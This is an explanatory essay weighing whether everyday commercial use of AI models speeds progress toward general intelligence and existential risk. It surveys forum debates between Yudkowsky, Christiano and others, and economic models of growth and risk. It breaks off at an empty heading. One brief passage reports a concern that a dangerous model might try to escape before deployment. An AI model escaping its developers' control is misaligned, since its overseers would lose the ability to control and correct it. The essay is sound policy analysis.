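# Everyday usefulness of AI and progress toward general intelligence: does near-term benefit bring risk closer?

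## The question and its terms

Suppose an insurance company pays a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for an AI model that drafts customer letters and fixes software faults. The developer spends part of its income on training a stronger successor. Though the insurer bought the model for everyday work, it also helps fund, in a small way, the leading developers' effort to build general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some of those leading this effort are uneasy about it. According to The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to understand and control them. The question is whether ordinary purchases like the insurer's bring a dangerous system closer, and whether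 AI's benefits in the meantime make up for that.

The products in question are mostly large language models. A developer trains such a model on a vast amount of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage, then trains it further to follow requests. The same model can write letters, fix code, translate contracts and answer tax questions. This makes everyday use hard to separate from the pursuit of general intelligence, because customers use the same general ability that developers are trying to extend.

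### The basic terms

Mundane utility is the ordinary practical value people get from AI now, such as faster writing, coding, search and translation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, did much to popularize the phrase, though it is unclear whether he coined it. In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz (2023) used it as a heading for his thoughts on replacing the search engine with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. He liked that a chat keeps the context of earlier questions and lets the user explain what they are after, but he disliked having to verify everything because the chatbot made things up. A few months later, in *AI #11*, he applied the phrase to a scheme for trading shares based on an automatic reading of the headlines. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" was still a standing heading in *AI #162* in spring 2026, now with a note about freeing up time from chores. Mowshowitz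 uses "mundane" as a neutral term to distinguish these everyday uses from the possibility, which he takes seriously, that AI destroys everything of value.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, and the date matters a great deal. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Older abilities also become cheaper to use. The computer scientist Colin Raffel passes on reports that some recent models that anyone can download and run on modest home hardware are nearly as useful for coding as the closed frontier models of late 2025. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel also doubts that a person who wants a taco recipe needs a model able to settle open problems in mathematics. The insurer might likewise get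 good letters from a model well behind the frontier.

General intelligence is the least precisely defined of these terms. The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that the models of its day depend on skills that developers build in beforehand. It contrasts them with "actual AGI", which it describes as billions of human-like minds on a server that can copy and merge what they learn. A system that did most office work competently might meet the definition above but not fit this description. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that the idea is so imprecise that people may not know whether someone has built AGI even after the fact.

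This looseness also affects timelines. A timeline is the date when general intelligence is expected to arrive, and "shortening" it means moving that date earlier. *Thoughts on AI progress* expects actual AGI within a decade or two. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) mentions an Anthropic co-founder who thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027. These forecasts concern different milestones, so the gap between them does not measure a disagreement about one date.

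Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most harms that AI causes or might cause are far less severe. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, written in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) places these harms on a spectrum according to how capable a model must be to cause them. He thinks that mass fraudulent emails need models not much better than those of early 2025, that mass unemployment needs considerably better ones, and that human extinction is at the far end of the spectrum. The ordering helps to connect present harms with remote ones, but it doesn't include estimates of how likely any of them are.

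### Three claims that often run together

Arguments about payments like the insurer's tend to bundle three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

1. Useful AI brings general intelligence sooner.
2. General intelligence is more dangerous if it comes sooner.
3. Useful AI makes people better able to cope with what comes.

A passage in Mowshowitz's first newsletter shows how easily they merge. He believed he knew some fairly easy ways to make chatbots invent fewer things. He reasoned that he should keep quiet either way, because publishing the methods would speed up AI and raise the risk of catastrophe if they worked, and would be pointless if they didn't. He assumed that a more reliable chatbot brings general intelligence sooner and that reaching it sooner is dangerous. He left out any good that more reliable answers might do by helping the public understand events,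 including developments in AI. He also left out the counterfactual effect of publishing, which is the difference it would make compared with what would have happened without it. Mowshowitz thought he could probably program some of the fixes himself. Microsoft and OpenAI could presumably have found fixes that simple too, so his silence would have delayed AI very little.

Whether useful AI brings general intelligence sooner depends on the use. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought give automated negotiation as an example of a tool peripheral to AI progress. It could shorten timelines by adding to the excitement that attracts investment, or lengthen them by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and they expect the net effect to be very small. They are more cautious about tools that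 automate research, because methods that work in one field may spill over into others. By that standard, the insurer's letters hardly matter, but its code repairs are more relevant because AI developers also write code.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that institutions can step in at many points along the long causal chain from a new capability to its effects on society. They therefore see less reason to worry about how fast capabilities grow. 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, objects that a sufficiently dangerous model is a hazard as soon as it exists, because hackers could steal it or it could try to escape before anyone deploys it.

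Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the fullest statement of the hope that AI will help people cope. It calls rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk but recommends speeding up parts of that progress, namely tools for forecasting, for reaching and verifying agreements, and for automating research on AI safety. It argues that even a gain of a few months could matter if a protective technology then arrives before the danger it guards against. This is a case of differential progress, a change in which technologies come first. Everyday uses such as drafting letters do not obviously help people prepare for such dangers. Forethought concedes that some coordination tools could help a small clique take and hold power. Carlini's examples also show potential for misuse, since the efficiency that makes a model good at routine correspondence also makes it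 good at fraud and surveillance.

The net effect on existential risk therefore depends on both when general intelligence arrives and how well people have prepared for it. Readers who reject the table's assumption that an earlier arrival is more dangerous can ignore the difference between its rows.

| | People are better prepared | People are no better prepared |
|---|---|---|
| **General intelligence comes sooner** | Risk may rise or fall. Example: a tool that automates safety research and also speeds AI research in general. | Risk rises. Example: a coding assistant whose sales and use merely hasten the next model. |
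| **General intelligence comes no sooner** | Risk falls. Example: a system that runs on an existing model and watches for new pathogens. | Risk hardly changes, and people keep the benefit. Example: a recipe from a small model on a home computer. |

The hard case is a tool that both hastens general intelligence and improves preparation for it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh the expected benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better the world's position would be if it went without the tool and kept the extra time. In an invented example, if every extra month of preparation lowers existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, a tool that brings general intelligence forward by two months must lower the risk by more than 0.2 points in some other way to be worth having on safety grounds. Nobody knows either side of this comparison with any confidence, so people who agree on the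 method can still disagree about nearly every tool.

### How everyday use might act on the frontier

Everyday use might speed up the frontier through these channels:

- Customers' payments help to cover the cost of training, and that cost in turn presses developers to find more customers, which is how Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* explains Anthropic's joint venture to place its engineers in companies outside the technology industry.
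- Questions and ratings from users show a developer where its model fails and supply material for further training, and the writer Gwern, in remarks that Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #1*, counted years of user feedback among OpenAI's "crown jewels".
- Demand from customers pays for chips that can also train new models, a link that the "hardwired pause" in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* would cut by replacing them with chips fit only to run approved models.
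- Researchers use existing models to improve training methods and try out new ideas, so that each model speeds work on its successor, as *AI breakout time* argues.
- Competition for users hurries developers along, and the programmer Simon Willison (2023) passed on a press account in which OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies.
- A public release also gives followers something to learn from: ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow so closely.

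Other channels might slow the frontier or lower the risk:

- Computing power that answers customers' questions is not training a new model, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one way to enforce a temporary pause, a rule that companies devote all of it to serving customers.
- Engineers who build products for banks and farms have less time to build the next frontier model.
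- Better forecasts and better fact-checking could help people to see dangers earlier and to make sounder decisions about them.
- Wide use can give early warning, as when chatbots that flatter their users turned out to feed some people's delusions, a harm that took most observers by surprise, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

Several of these channels can have opposing effects within a single product. Narayanan and Kapoor describe OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, as part of a shift in emphasis from models to products. It chose automatically between a quick answer and a slower, more reasoned one, which brought many more people to reasoning models that hardly anyone had been using. Work on such features takes effort away from improving raw capability. But the features also attract customers, whose payments can buy more chips, so diverting computing power to customers this year may make a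 larger training run possible later.

### The main positions

Some people want to slow frontier development while spreading existing tools. They believe one can happen without the other, and 80,000 Hours says that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow while people went on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do today. Those who want to build fast believe that doing so brings both benefits and safety, and *AI is not normal technology* argues on military grounds that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat AI as societies treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and put most of the effort into how people deploy it and how well institutions absorb shocks. Others want governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning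 AI far beyond human ability, and If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* points to the highly concentrated supply chain for AI chips as a way to do so.

Ravi Kumar S, the chief executive of the technology services company Cognizant, also opposes slowing down, and signed an opinion piece in *Time* against it, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026). The proposals he opposes would affect users differently. A pause on training leaves the insurer with the model it already has. A rule that makes developers test new models for longer before release does not slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk points out. The insurer would wait longer for its next model while laboratories continued to develop more capable ones.

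How much people would lose from a pause on training depends on why they do not get more out of AI already. The National blames organisations. It cites surveys in which 88 per cent of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, but generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of working hours by that August. It concludes that most firms are far from making full use of the AI they have. *Thoughts on AI progress* dismisses this kind of explanation as "cope" and blames the models, which in its view lack the abilities that broad economic value requires. If The National is right, the insurer would lose little from a pause for some years. If the essay is right, a pause would postpone much of the mundane utility that people expect from AI, because it depends on models that do not exist yet. Both rely largely on evidence from 2025, and stronger models have come out since.

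*How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how much economic growth and growth in capabilities the world would lose over one year, five years or longer if frontier training stopped. It assumes that anyone could download models as strong as the best of 2026, and that people could still adjust them, improve the software around them and reorganise companies to use them. The person who posted the question had not seen a great analysis of it.

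## Informal arguments: does faster progress leave less time for safety?

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether slower growth might improve the chances of Friendly AI, his term for a system that keeps good goals even as it improves itself. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on keeping very capable AI safe. He had grown up thinking of economic growth as one of the largest sources of human welfare, and he still thought so for any future without dangerous AI. The post drew 175 comments, which include most of the informal arguments about speed and safety.

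### A race between two kinds of research

Yudkowsky's argument has five steps:

1. How the long-run future goes depends mainly on whether people build safe AI before somebody builds unsafe AI.
2. Safe AI needs a theory of how a system can improve itself without losing its goals, and perhaps also a way of giving it the right goals to begin with. Such work is mathematical and proceeds by insights that build on one another.
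3. Developers can cobble unsafe AI together from many pieces, which separate teams can work on at the same time.
4. Unsafe AI also gains more from raw computing power.
5. Economic growth pays for more researchers and more computers, so it brings unsafe AI closer without doing as much for safe AI.

He would rather live in a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035.

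Suppose, for illustration, that safe AI requires a chain of insights that takes 20 years because each depends on the one before, while unsafe AI requires 40,000 researcher-years of work that can be divided among any number of people. With 1,000 researchers, unsafe AI takes 40 years, so safe AI is ready 20 years earlier. If growth pays for 2,500 researchers, unsafe AI takes 16 years and arrives four years before safe AI. Hiring more safety researchers would not help, because they would have to wait for the same insights. Better computers could have a similar effect without any hiring. If they halved the work that unsafe AI requires, the original 1,000 researchers would finish in 20 years, at the same time as safe AI.

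Yudkowsky expected people to reply that a richer world would spend more on safety too. He agreed, but said it would also spend more on AI in general, and he thought most AI work was pushing toward unsafe systems. He responded similarly to the hope that growth would produce more geniuses, saying that some of them would work on unsafe AI.

Yudkowsky asked whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to help the world economy grow. He did not propose trying to slow it, which he thought would achieve little and carry risks of its own. He had ideas for raising growth, such as a national network of robotic electric cars, but felt inhibited about publishing them. Mowshowitz reasoned similarly ten years later about his fixes for chatbots. Silence probably made as little difference in Yudkowsky's case, since he thought his writing had only a tiny chance of bringing such schemes about.

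### More researchers, or faster ones?

Later that June Katja Grace, another participant, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth should have the opposite effect, because it is more like slowing time down than speeding it up. If the population stays about the same, each person in a more productive economy gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher who spends less time driving and doing chores has more time to think, and so gets further before retiring and being replaced by a beginner. One person can then do in sequence what several people would have done in parallel, and a long chain of insights requires sequential work.

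The invented example can accommodate both views. If there are still 1,000 researchers but everyone, including the safety researchers, works two and a half times as fast, unsafe AI again takes 16 years. The chain of insights now takes eight, so safe AI comes first. In general, if growth multiplies the number of capability researchers by *h* and everyone's speed by *s*, unsafe AI takes 40/(*h* × *s*) years and safe AI takes 20/*s*. Safe AI comes first whenever *h* is less than 2, and increasing *s* shortens its lead in years without changing the order.

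The disagreement is therefore partly about whether growth adds people to the field. Grace saw no obvious reason why it should. Yudkowsky thought that a wealthier planet would have more AI researchers, other things being equal. The population wouldn't have to grow for this to happen, because people can move into AI from other fields. It is also unclear how much prosperity speeds up insight. A driverless car may give a mathematician an extra hour a day without making that hour more productive. Grace acknowledged that growth might speed up some activities and leave people's ability to think and prepare unchanged, but she did not find this obvious and considered it a separate argument.

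Other commenters doubted that safety research is so sequential. Vaniver suspected that people tend to see their own work as a chain of insights and other people's as something that teams can divide up. To check this, Vaniver suggested asking whether you would rather have two copies of yourself working for six months or one working for a year, and then asking the same about somebody in another field. Owencb pointed out that peer review and similar institutions already let many people share work that looks sequential, and have helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly. Yudkowsky conceded that thousands of people could usefully work on safe AI in a secret project run by a wise enough government, but he thought such a government was politically impossible.

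Wei Dai, another participant, had a separate reason to worry about growth. He supposed that unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and that each year the world does 10 units of work on unsafe AI and 1 on safe AI. Without growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives in about 35. In both cases, only 100 of the 2,000 units needed for safe AI are done by then, but growth leaves about 65 fewer years in which the proportions might change.

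Yudkowsky suggested that this something might be effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It was taking an interest in AI safety and growing faster than the economy. owencb thought this was the best single argument that growth might be harmful, but it depends on how much economic growth speeds up the movement's growth. If an economy that grows 1 per cent faster makes the movement grow less than 1 per cent faster, slower economic growth gives the movement more time to catch up. owencb guessed, with little confidence, that the effect is this small, and nobody in the thread knew how to measure it.

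### Would a better-educated public help?

The longest exchange was between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Christiano broke the case against growth into five claims. He thought none of them warranted more than an even chance, and put the probability that all five were true below 1 per cent. He estimated that even if they were all true, a year in which the economy was 1 per cent more productive would make the future only about 0.002 per cent worse. After allowing for the low probability of the five claims, he put the expected harm at 0.00002 per cent. He thought that growth's effect on the risk of war would by itself be several orders of magnitude larger.

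Yudkowsky objected that almost anything looks improbable when divided into enough steps, even a moon landing that has already happened. Such lists tend to include unnecessary steps and leave out other routes to the same result. He considered one of Christiano's five claims irrelevant, merged two others, and offered odds of between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 on the claims that remained. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives the argument a probability of roughly a half to two-thirds. He also cared more about the direction of the effect than its size, since even a tiny harm settles the matter unless there is a larger benefit.

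Christiano thought that speeding up everything at once would be neutral, so the effect of growth depends on which things it speeds up. Growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, such as teaching, governing and research. It does not speed up ageing or natural disasters, and it speeds up wars and accidents less than it speeds up those activities. In his view, if people are mostly trying to do good things, the net effect should be good.

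Yudkowsky asked whether this still held in a fast transition, in which one project's AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Christiano thought such a transition unlikely, but he expected education and better public discussion to help even then. Someone might have to decide whether to switch on a system, or colleagues might disagree about which line of research was safer, and people who respond to sound arguments would be more likely to choose well. Yudkowsky answered that growth also makes the decision come sooner, because it would come at a certain level of scientific development, and a faster-growing world would reach that level after less thought. He suggested comparing the world of 2013 with one that had reached the same level of development by 2003.

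Christiano replied that some things do not keep pace with the economy. If the number of wars depends partly on how many years pass, a faster-growing world will go through fewer wars before any given technology arrives. People also age at the same speed however fast the economy grows, so if everything becomes 1 per cent more efficient, a person gets 1 per cent more education in a lifetime.

Their disagreement is about which processes depend on calendar time and which speed up with the economy. Faster growth leaves less time for those that depend on calendar time, which helps when they are harmful, such as wars, and hurts when they are helpful, such as slow insights or the spread of concern about AI. Neither man had measurements to show which group matters more. After the debate, Yudkowsky and Wei Dai were both less sure that growth was harmful, though Yudkowsky had not given up the view.

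### Why the cause of growth matters

In the version of the thread that lists scores by name, the highest-rated criticism came from Kawoomba, who argued that growth was the wrong thing to look at. Kawoomba's reason was that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any other influence can outweigh the general rate of growth. For example, a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but greatly speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed with the point about research. Luke_A_Somers added that high growth with complete peace would be much better than the reverse, because companies are more likely than a nation at war to be satisfied with AI that remains a tool. That contrast is weaker now that several leading companies say general intelligence is their goal.

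Brian Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, collects further reasons to think that economic growth could either raise or lower the risk from AI. He reports the researcher Carl Shulman's observation that rising incomes go together with stable democracy and peace, and that AI may be only loosely tied to the economy as a whole. If slower growth led to wars, and the wars to an arms race, a poorer world could get dangerous AI sooner. But a richer world can afford more weapons, and growth in poor countries would let more of them join the race. In hard times, a government may disarm, but it may also spend less on safety checks.

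Tomasik adds a distinction between a society's wealth and how fast it got rich. He takes it as uncontroversial that a richer world is more reflective. He asks whether a society at a given level of wealth and technology is wiser if it got there quickly or slowly. He imagines people in the Middle Ages advancing rapidly to the point of nearly building general intelligence. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved along the way, but they would have missed centuries of philosophy and political reform. He also compares growth to the formation of crystals, which have fewer defects when they form slowly, though he says this comparison is only suggestive. The medieval example assumes that the extra centuries brought improvement.

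The answer also depends on what determines when AI arrives. If it arrives when the economy reaches a certain size, slower growth leaves more time for wisdom to accumulate first. But if it arrives after a certain total amount of work, as in the example of the 40,000 researcher-years, it eventually arrives even without growth. Tomasik notes that if moral progress stopped whenever growth did, which he calls obviously unrealistic, people should prefer growth, because a stagnant society would eventually get the same technology without having become any wiser.

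### Christiano on progress and prosperity

The most common defence of growth is that progress has made life better for centuries, so more of it should make the future better. *On progress and prosperity* (Christiano, 2014) argues that past gains are poor evidence about the very long run. Progress has gone with better lives because better technology improves the lives of the people who have it and helps them develop the next improvement. Once we know this mechanism, the historical pattern adds no further evidence, and predictions about the distant future should depend on whether the mechanism will still work then.

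Christiano thinks that growth must eventually reach a limit, and that people who live after that will be about equally well off whether it came quickly or slowly. Replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant to live through, but everything afterwards would just have happened a hundred years sooner. For the claim that growth has a limit, he draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who calculates in *Slow Growth Is Plenty Fast* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that at industrial rates the economy would double a thousand times in about 15,000 years. That would multiply its capacity by 10 to the power of 300, and the visible universe has only about 10 to the power of 80 atoms. At the rates typical of farming societies, the same growth would take a million years, which is still brief by cosmic standards.

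Faster progress might still matter if it helped people survive some danger along the way. Christiano argues that people themselves create nearly all the dangers that could permanently change humanity's prospects. Technology produces both these dangers and the means of dealing with them, so faster progress brings both forward at almost the same rate. He also considers whether fast growth might make a society function better at each stage of development. This is similar to the argument he made to Yudkowsky a year earlier, but here he calls it speculative.

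If the effects of faster overall progress nearly cancel out, the main consideration is the balance between creating problems and solving them. Christiano therefore rates differential progress as about ten times as important as progress in general, a figure based on judgement rather than calculation. One commenter pointed out that acceleration could still be the better choice if a project could speed progress up by more than ten times as much as it could redirect it.

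He therefore values better decision-making more than automation, because automation mostly lets people do what they were already doing in less time, while better decisions can change which problems they create and how they respond. Similarly, he says faster AI progress would be "a huge boon for this generation's welfare", but he thinks understanding where AI is going is probably more important, because it makes a bad outcome less likely, while faster progress only makes the outcome come sooner.

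This argument depends on giving the welfare of future people nearly the same weight as that of people alive now. Christiano says the ordinary case for progress is correct, and even decisive, for anyone concerned only with the next hundred years, or perhaps the next five hundred. He finds his own position painful because slower growth would make living people and their children worse off. Someone who cares mainly about present customers and patients could accept all of his reasoning and still want useful AI as soon as possible.

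A commenter challenged the claim that the main dangers are human-made. On this view, general progress is valuable because a more advanced civilisation would have a better chance against asteroids, supervolcanoes and visitors from other planets, whose timing does not depend on human progress. If such an event has a 0.01 per cent chance of happening each year, and progress continues for another thousand years, there is about a 10 per cent chance that one will happen while the level of technology still makes a difference.

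Christiano put the annual risk below 0.01 per cent, but his main reply was that the thousand years are irrelevant, because moving all of progress forward by one year spares humanity one year of exposure to these dangers. That lowers the total risk by at most 0.01 percentage points. Making progress 1 per cent faster for a year would gain a hundredth of that, about one chance in a million. Cutting the danger from natural disasters by 1 per cent for the same year would gain just as much, and would probably be far cheaper, because the world already puts enormous effort into general progress and very little into asteroid defence.

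The commenter accepted that the value of an extra year is the annual risk, but doubted that anyone knows how to change the direction of progress. The commenter thought people had succeeded in speeding it up, but found "improving institutional decision-making" too vague to picture in practice. Christiano believed that such work had succeeded in the past. Another participant conceded that easy, concrete examples are hard to find because people tend to be doing them already. The arithmetic therefore rules out asteroids as a reason to speed up progress in general, but it doesn't establish that anyone can reliably change its direction instead.

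### From economic growth to AI products

Economists have since built formal models of growth and existential risk, but the informal arguments are already hard to apply to AI products. General growth funds AI research indirectly. A better harvest or a shorter commute makes the world richer, and some of the gain may eventually pay for AI. The insurer's payment for an AI product goes straight to a developer. Christiano's estimate that the harm is tiny and Shulman's argument about loose coupling both concern the indirect route, so neither gives much reassurance about AI products. The insurer's payment may be small, but a larger share of it can go toward frontier AI development than of a general gain in wealth.

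In the 2013 thread, RHollerith asked how bad it would be to invent something like a better programming language, which lets teams of programmers complete more complex projects. A modern coding assistant closely fits that description. RHollerith guessed, without a calculation, that such an invention would be much worse than a typical advance of equal economic value, and half to two-thirds as bad as an equally valuable improvement in general-purpose computer hardware.

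Yudkowsky was more confident that slower hardware progress would help than that recessions would. With weaker computers, researchers would need better algorithms, and he thought they would be much more likely to find ways to enhance human intelligence before they built AI. Tomasik reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's related concern that fast hardware progress can build up an overhang, so that one crucial software insight leads to a sudden jump in AI capability. Demand for AI products that need more chips adds to this concern, but asking a small model on a home computer for a recipe adds little.

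Arguments about the broader benefits of growth apply less well to AI products. Where growth promotes peace and democracy, it does so by making a whole society more prosperous, and an AI product contributes to this only as any other useful product would. Owencb also suggested that rich societies spend proportionally more on things that bring no quick return, including AI safety. But when the income goes to an AI developer, the developer decides how much to spend on safety, under pressure from competitors.

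Yudkowsky's premise about safety research also needs revising. He had in mind a theory that researchers would complete before the dangerous system existed. Much safety work now consists of experiments on existing models. Christiano, for example, helped develop human-feedback training this way. Many teams can divide such experiments among themselves, and some experiments cannot begin until a sufficiently capable model exists, so having that model earlier can help. But Yudkowsky's original worry stands if the decisive problems appear only in far more capable systems and require deep theory.

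AI assistants may change how sequential research is. A company can run many copies of a model at once, which is like hiring more researchers and most helps work that is easy to divide. A model that helped a theorist find and check each step sooner would also reduce the time needed for a chain of insights. In the earlier example, running more copies raises *h*, and completing each step sooner raises *s*.

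Christiano prefers better decisions to automation, which suggests favouring AI that helps people forecast and deliberate over AI that drafts letters. But even this may not be safer. Tomasik, discussing Shulman's proposals for forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, warns that they would also indirectly speed up technology, and that a single government might use them to get ahead in an arms race. He recommends judging each activity by its own effects, because a category such as "technology" or "social science" contains too many exceptions to be judged by its average.

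## Economic models of growth and existential risk

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about which dangers depend on calendar time and which on progress itself. Economists draw the same distinction using the hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet. Even a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year adds up to about a 9.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe within 50 years.

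### State risk and transition risk

State risk comes from spending time at a given level of technology. A world with nuclear weapons runs this risk every year, even if nobody invents anything new. Transition risk comes from each new step, such as training a stronger AI model with unknown properties. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction and called the second kind step risk, and Toby Ord later called it transition risk.

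In the invented example below, humanity must pass through a dangerous stretch of development that takes 50 years at the normal pace. The table shows what happens if development goes twice as fast.

| Pace and kind of danger | Years | Hazard per year | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 50 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Double speed, hazard unaffected by speed | 25 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Double speed, hazard rises in proportion to speed | 25 | 0.4% | 9.5% |
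| Double speed, hazard rises with the square of speed | 25 | 0.8% | 18% |

If all the risk is state risk, going faster roughly halves it. If every step carries a fixed risk, going faster brings the steps sooner but leaves the total risk unchanged. The last row might apply if hurried developers skipped tests, or if several risky projects running at the same time made each other more dangerous.

### Why a richer world might be safer

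Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually lowers existential risk in the long run. They first consider only state risk, the risk that comes from being at a given level of technology. If this hazard never falls toward zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any pace. If it falls quickly enough, faster progress lowers the total risk because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. Stopping permanently would also make a catastrophe certain, because the world would face the same hazard every year.

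So far there is no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner who can trade consumption for safety. Technology determines how much people could consume, *A*, and the planner chooses the fraction *x* that they do consume. The rest pays for safety, for example through bans on risky production or through pandemic detection. The hazard is then

hazard = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

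where *k* is a constant, α measures how quickly danger grows with technology and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. They assume that β is larger than α. This means that a society could make itself safer by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

Whether it would want to depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, but if γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before and satisfaction approaches a ceiling. The planner gives up consumption for safety until another 1 per cent of consumption is worth as much as the safety it could buy. As people get richer, that 1 per cent is worth less to them, while the future they could lose is worth at least as much as before, so the planner buys more safety. With γ at 1.5, the hazard eventually halves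 each time consumption quadruples.

In this model, a poor society spends nothing on safety, and its hazard rises as its technology advances. Once the society is wealthy enough, it starts spending on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as a country develops. Humanity has a chance of surviving in the long run only if γ is greater than 1.

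Their simulation uses a γ of 1.5, economic growth of 2 per cent a year and a present hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. In the simulation, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has roughly a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

### When acceleration still raises the risk

The result holds for an acceleration that is neutral between sectors, meaning it brings forward every technology that affects the hazard by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the acceleration is not neutral. Dangerous technology speeds up while a separate set of protective policies and tools improves at its old pace, and the chance of survival drops from a positive number to zero.

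Transition risk can also reverse the result. Suppose the hazard rises with the speed of progress to the power ζ. The three double-speed rows of the table then correspond to ζ = 0, 1 and 2. Without a policy response, acceleration raises total risk whenever ζ is greater than 1. Once society has begun to pay for safety, the threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 if β = 2 and γ = 1.5.

With those values and an ideal planner, doubling the speed would cut the risk in the toy example from 9.5 per cent to about 6.4 per cent instead of raising it to 18, even though the hazard rises with the square of speed. The risk falls because people respond to the greater danger by cutting their consumption by 43 per cent. The calculation also assumes that one sacrifice protects against every risky project under way at the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this is reasonable for monitoring sewage for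 new diseases, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. AI has both kinds of protection, since a general method for reading a model's internal workings may help with many models, but each model has to be tested afresh.

A bad enough policy failure can also overturn the result. A brief boom can do the same if it comes before society starts spending on safety and if technology then returns to its old path. Such a boom raises the hazard for a while without bringing the safer future any sooner.

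### How the claim has changed

Aschenbrenner posted the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name "leopold". He wrote in the abstract that faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. He allowed that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if larger economies are much more dangerous and research yields sharply diminishing returns. In an early abstract of their joint paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) wrote that acceleration typically lowers the risk, but they limited this claim to sector-neutral acceleration in the December 2024 version.

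In the December 2025 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) instead claim that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster development brings both more consumption and less risk, but above it people have to choose between the two.

A simple case shows why total risk might be lowest at a particular speed. If 0.15 points of the toy example's 0.2 per cent hazard are state risk, and the other 0.05 are transition risk that rises with the square of speed, total risk is lowest at about 1.7 times the normal pace. If the two shares are swapped, it is lowest at about 0.6 times the normal pace. The best speed is always above zero as long as there is some state risk. But the abstract gives no figure for the best speed, so it can't be used to judge whether AI is now moving too fast or too slowly.

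The business newsletter 2PM draws a much simpler lesson from the paper in *Strategy* (2026), telling executives that risk "is outrun" and that slowing technology usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. That goes too far, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result that catastrophe is certain applies to a permanent stop. At the hazard in their simulation, a two-year pause would add about 0.2 percentage points of risk, and safety work done in that time could easily reduce risk by more. They also say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because one of the main ways growth helps in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

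### Do AI products speed up everything equally?

AI products may not meet the neutrality condition. When an insurer pays for an AI product, the money goes directly to a frontier developer. It reaches vaccine makers, arms-control inspectors and legislators much later, if at all.

The insurer's use of the model is easier to defend than its payment for it. A general model that already exists can help a safety researcher write code as readily as it helps anyone else, and it may help people who design vaccines or draft laws. If use spread evenly, it could come fairly close to a neutral acceleration. Even then, some protection would lag, because governments need time to negotiate treaties and courts need time to settle who is liable for harm. These resemble the slow-moving protection in the counterexample. The paper therefore supports general prosperity more strongly than it supports spending on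 AI products.

### The assumption of good policy

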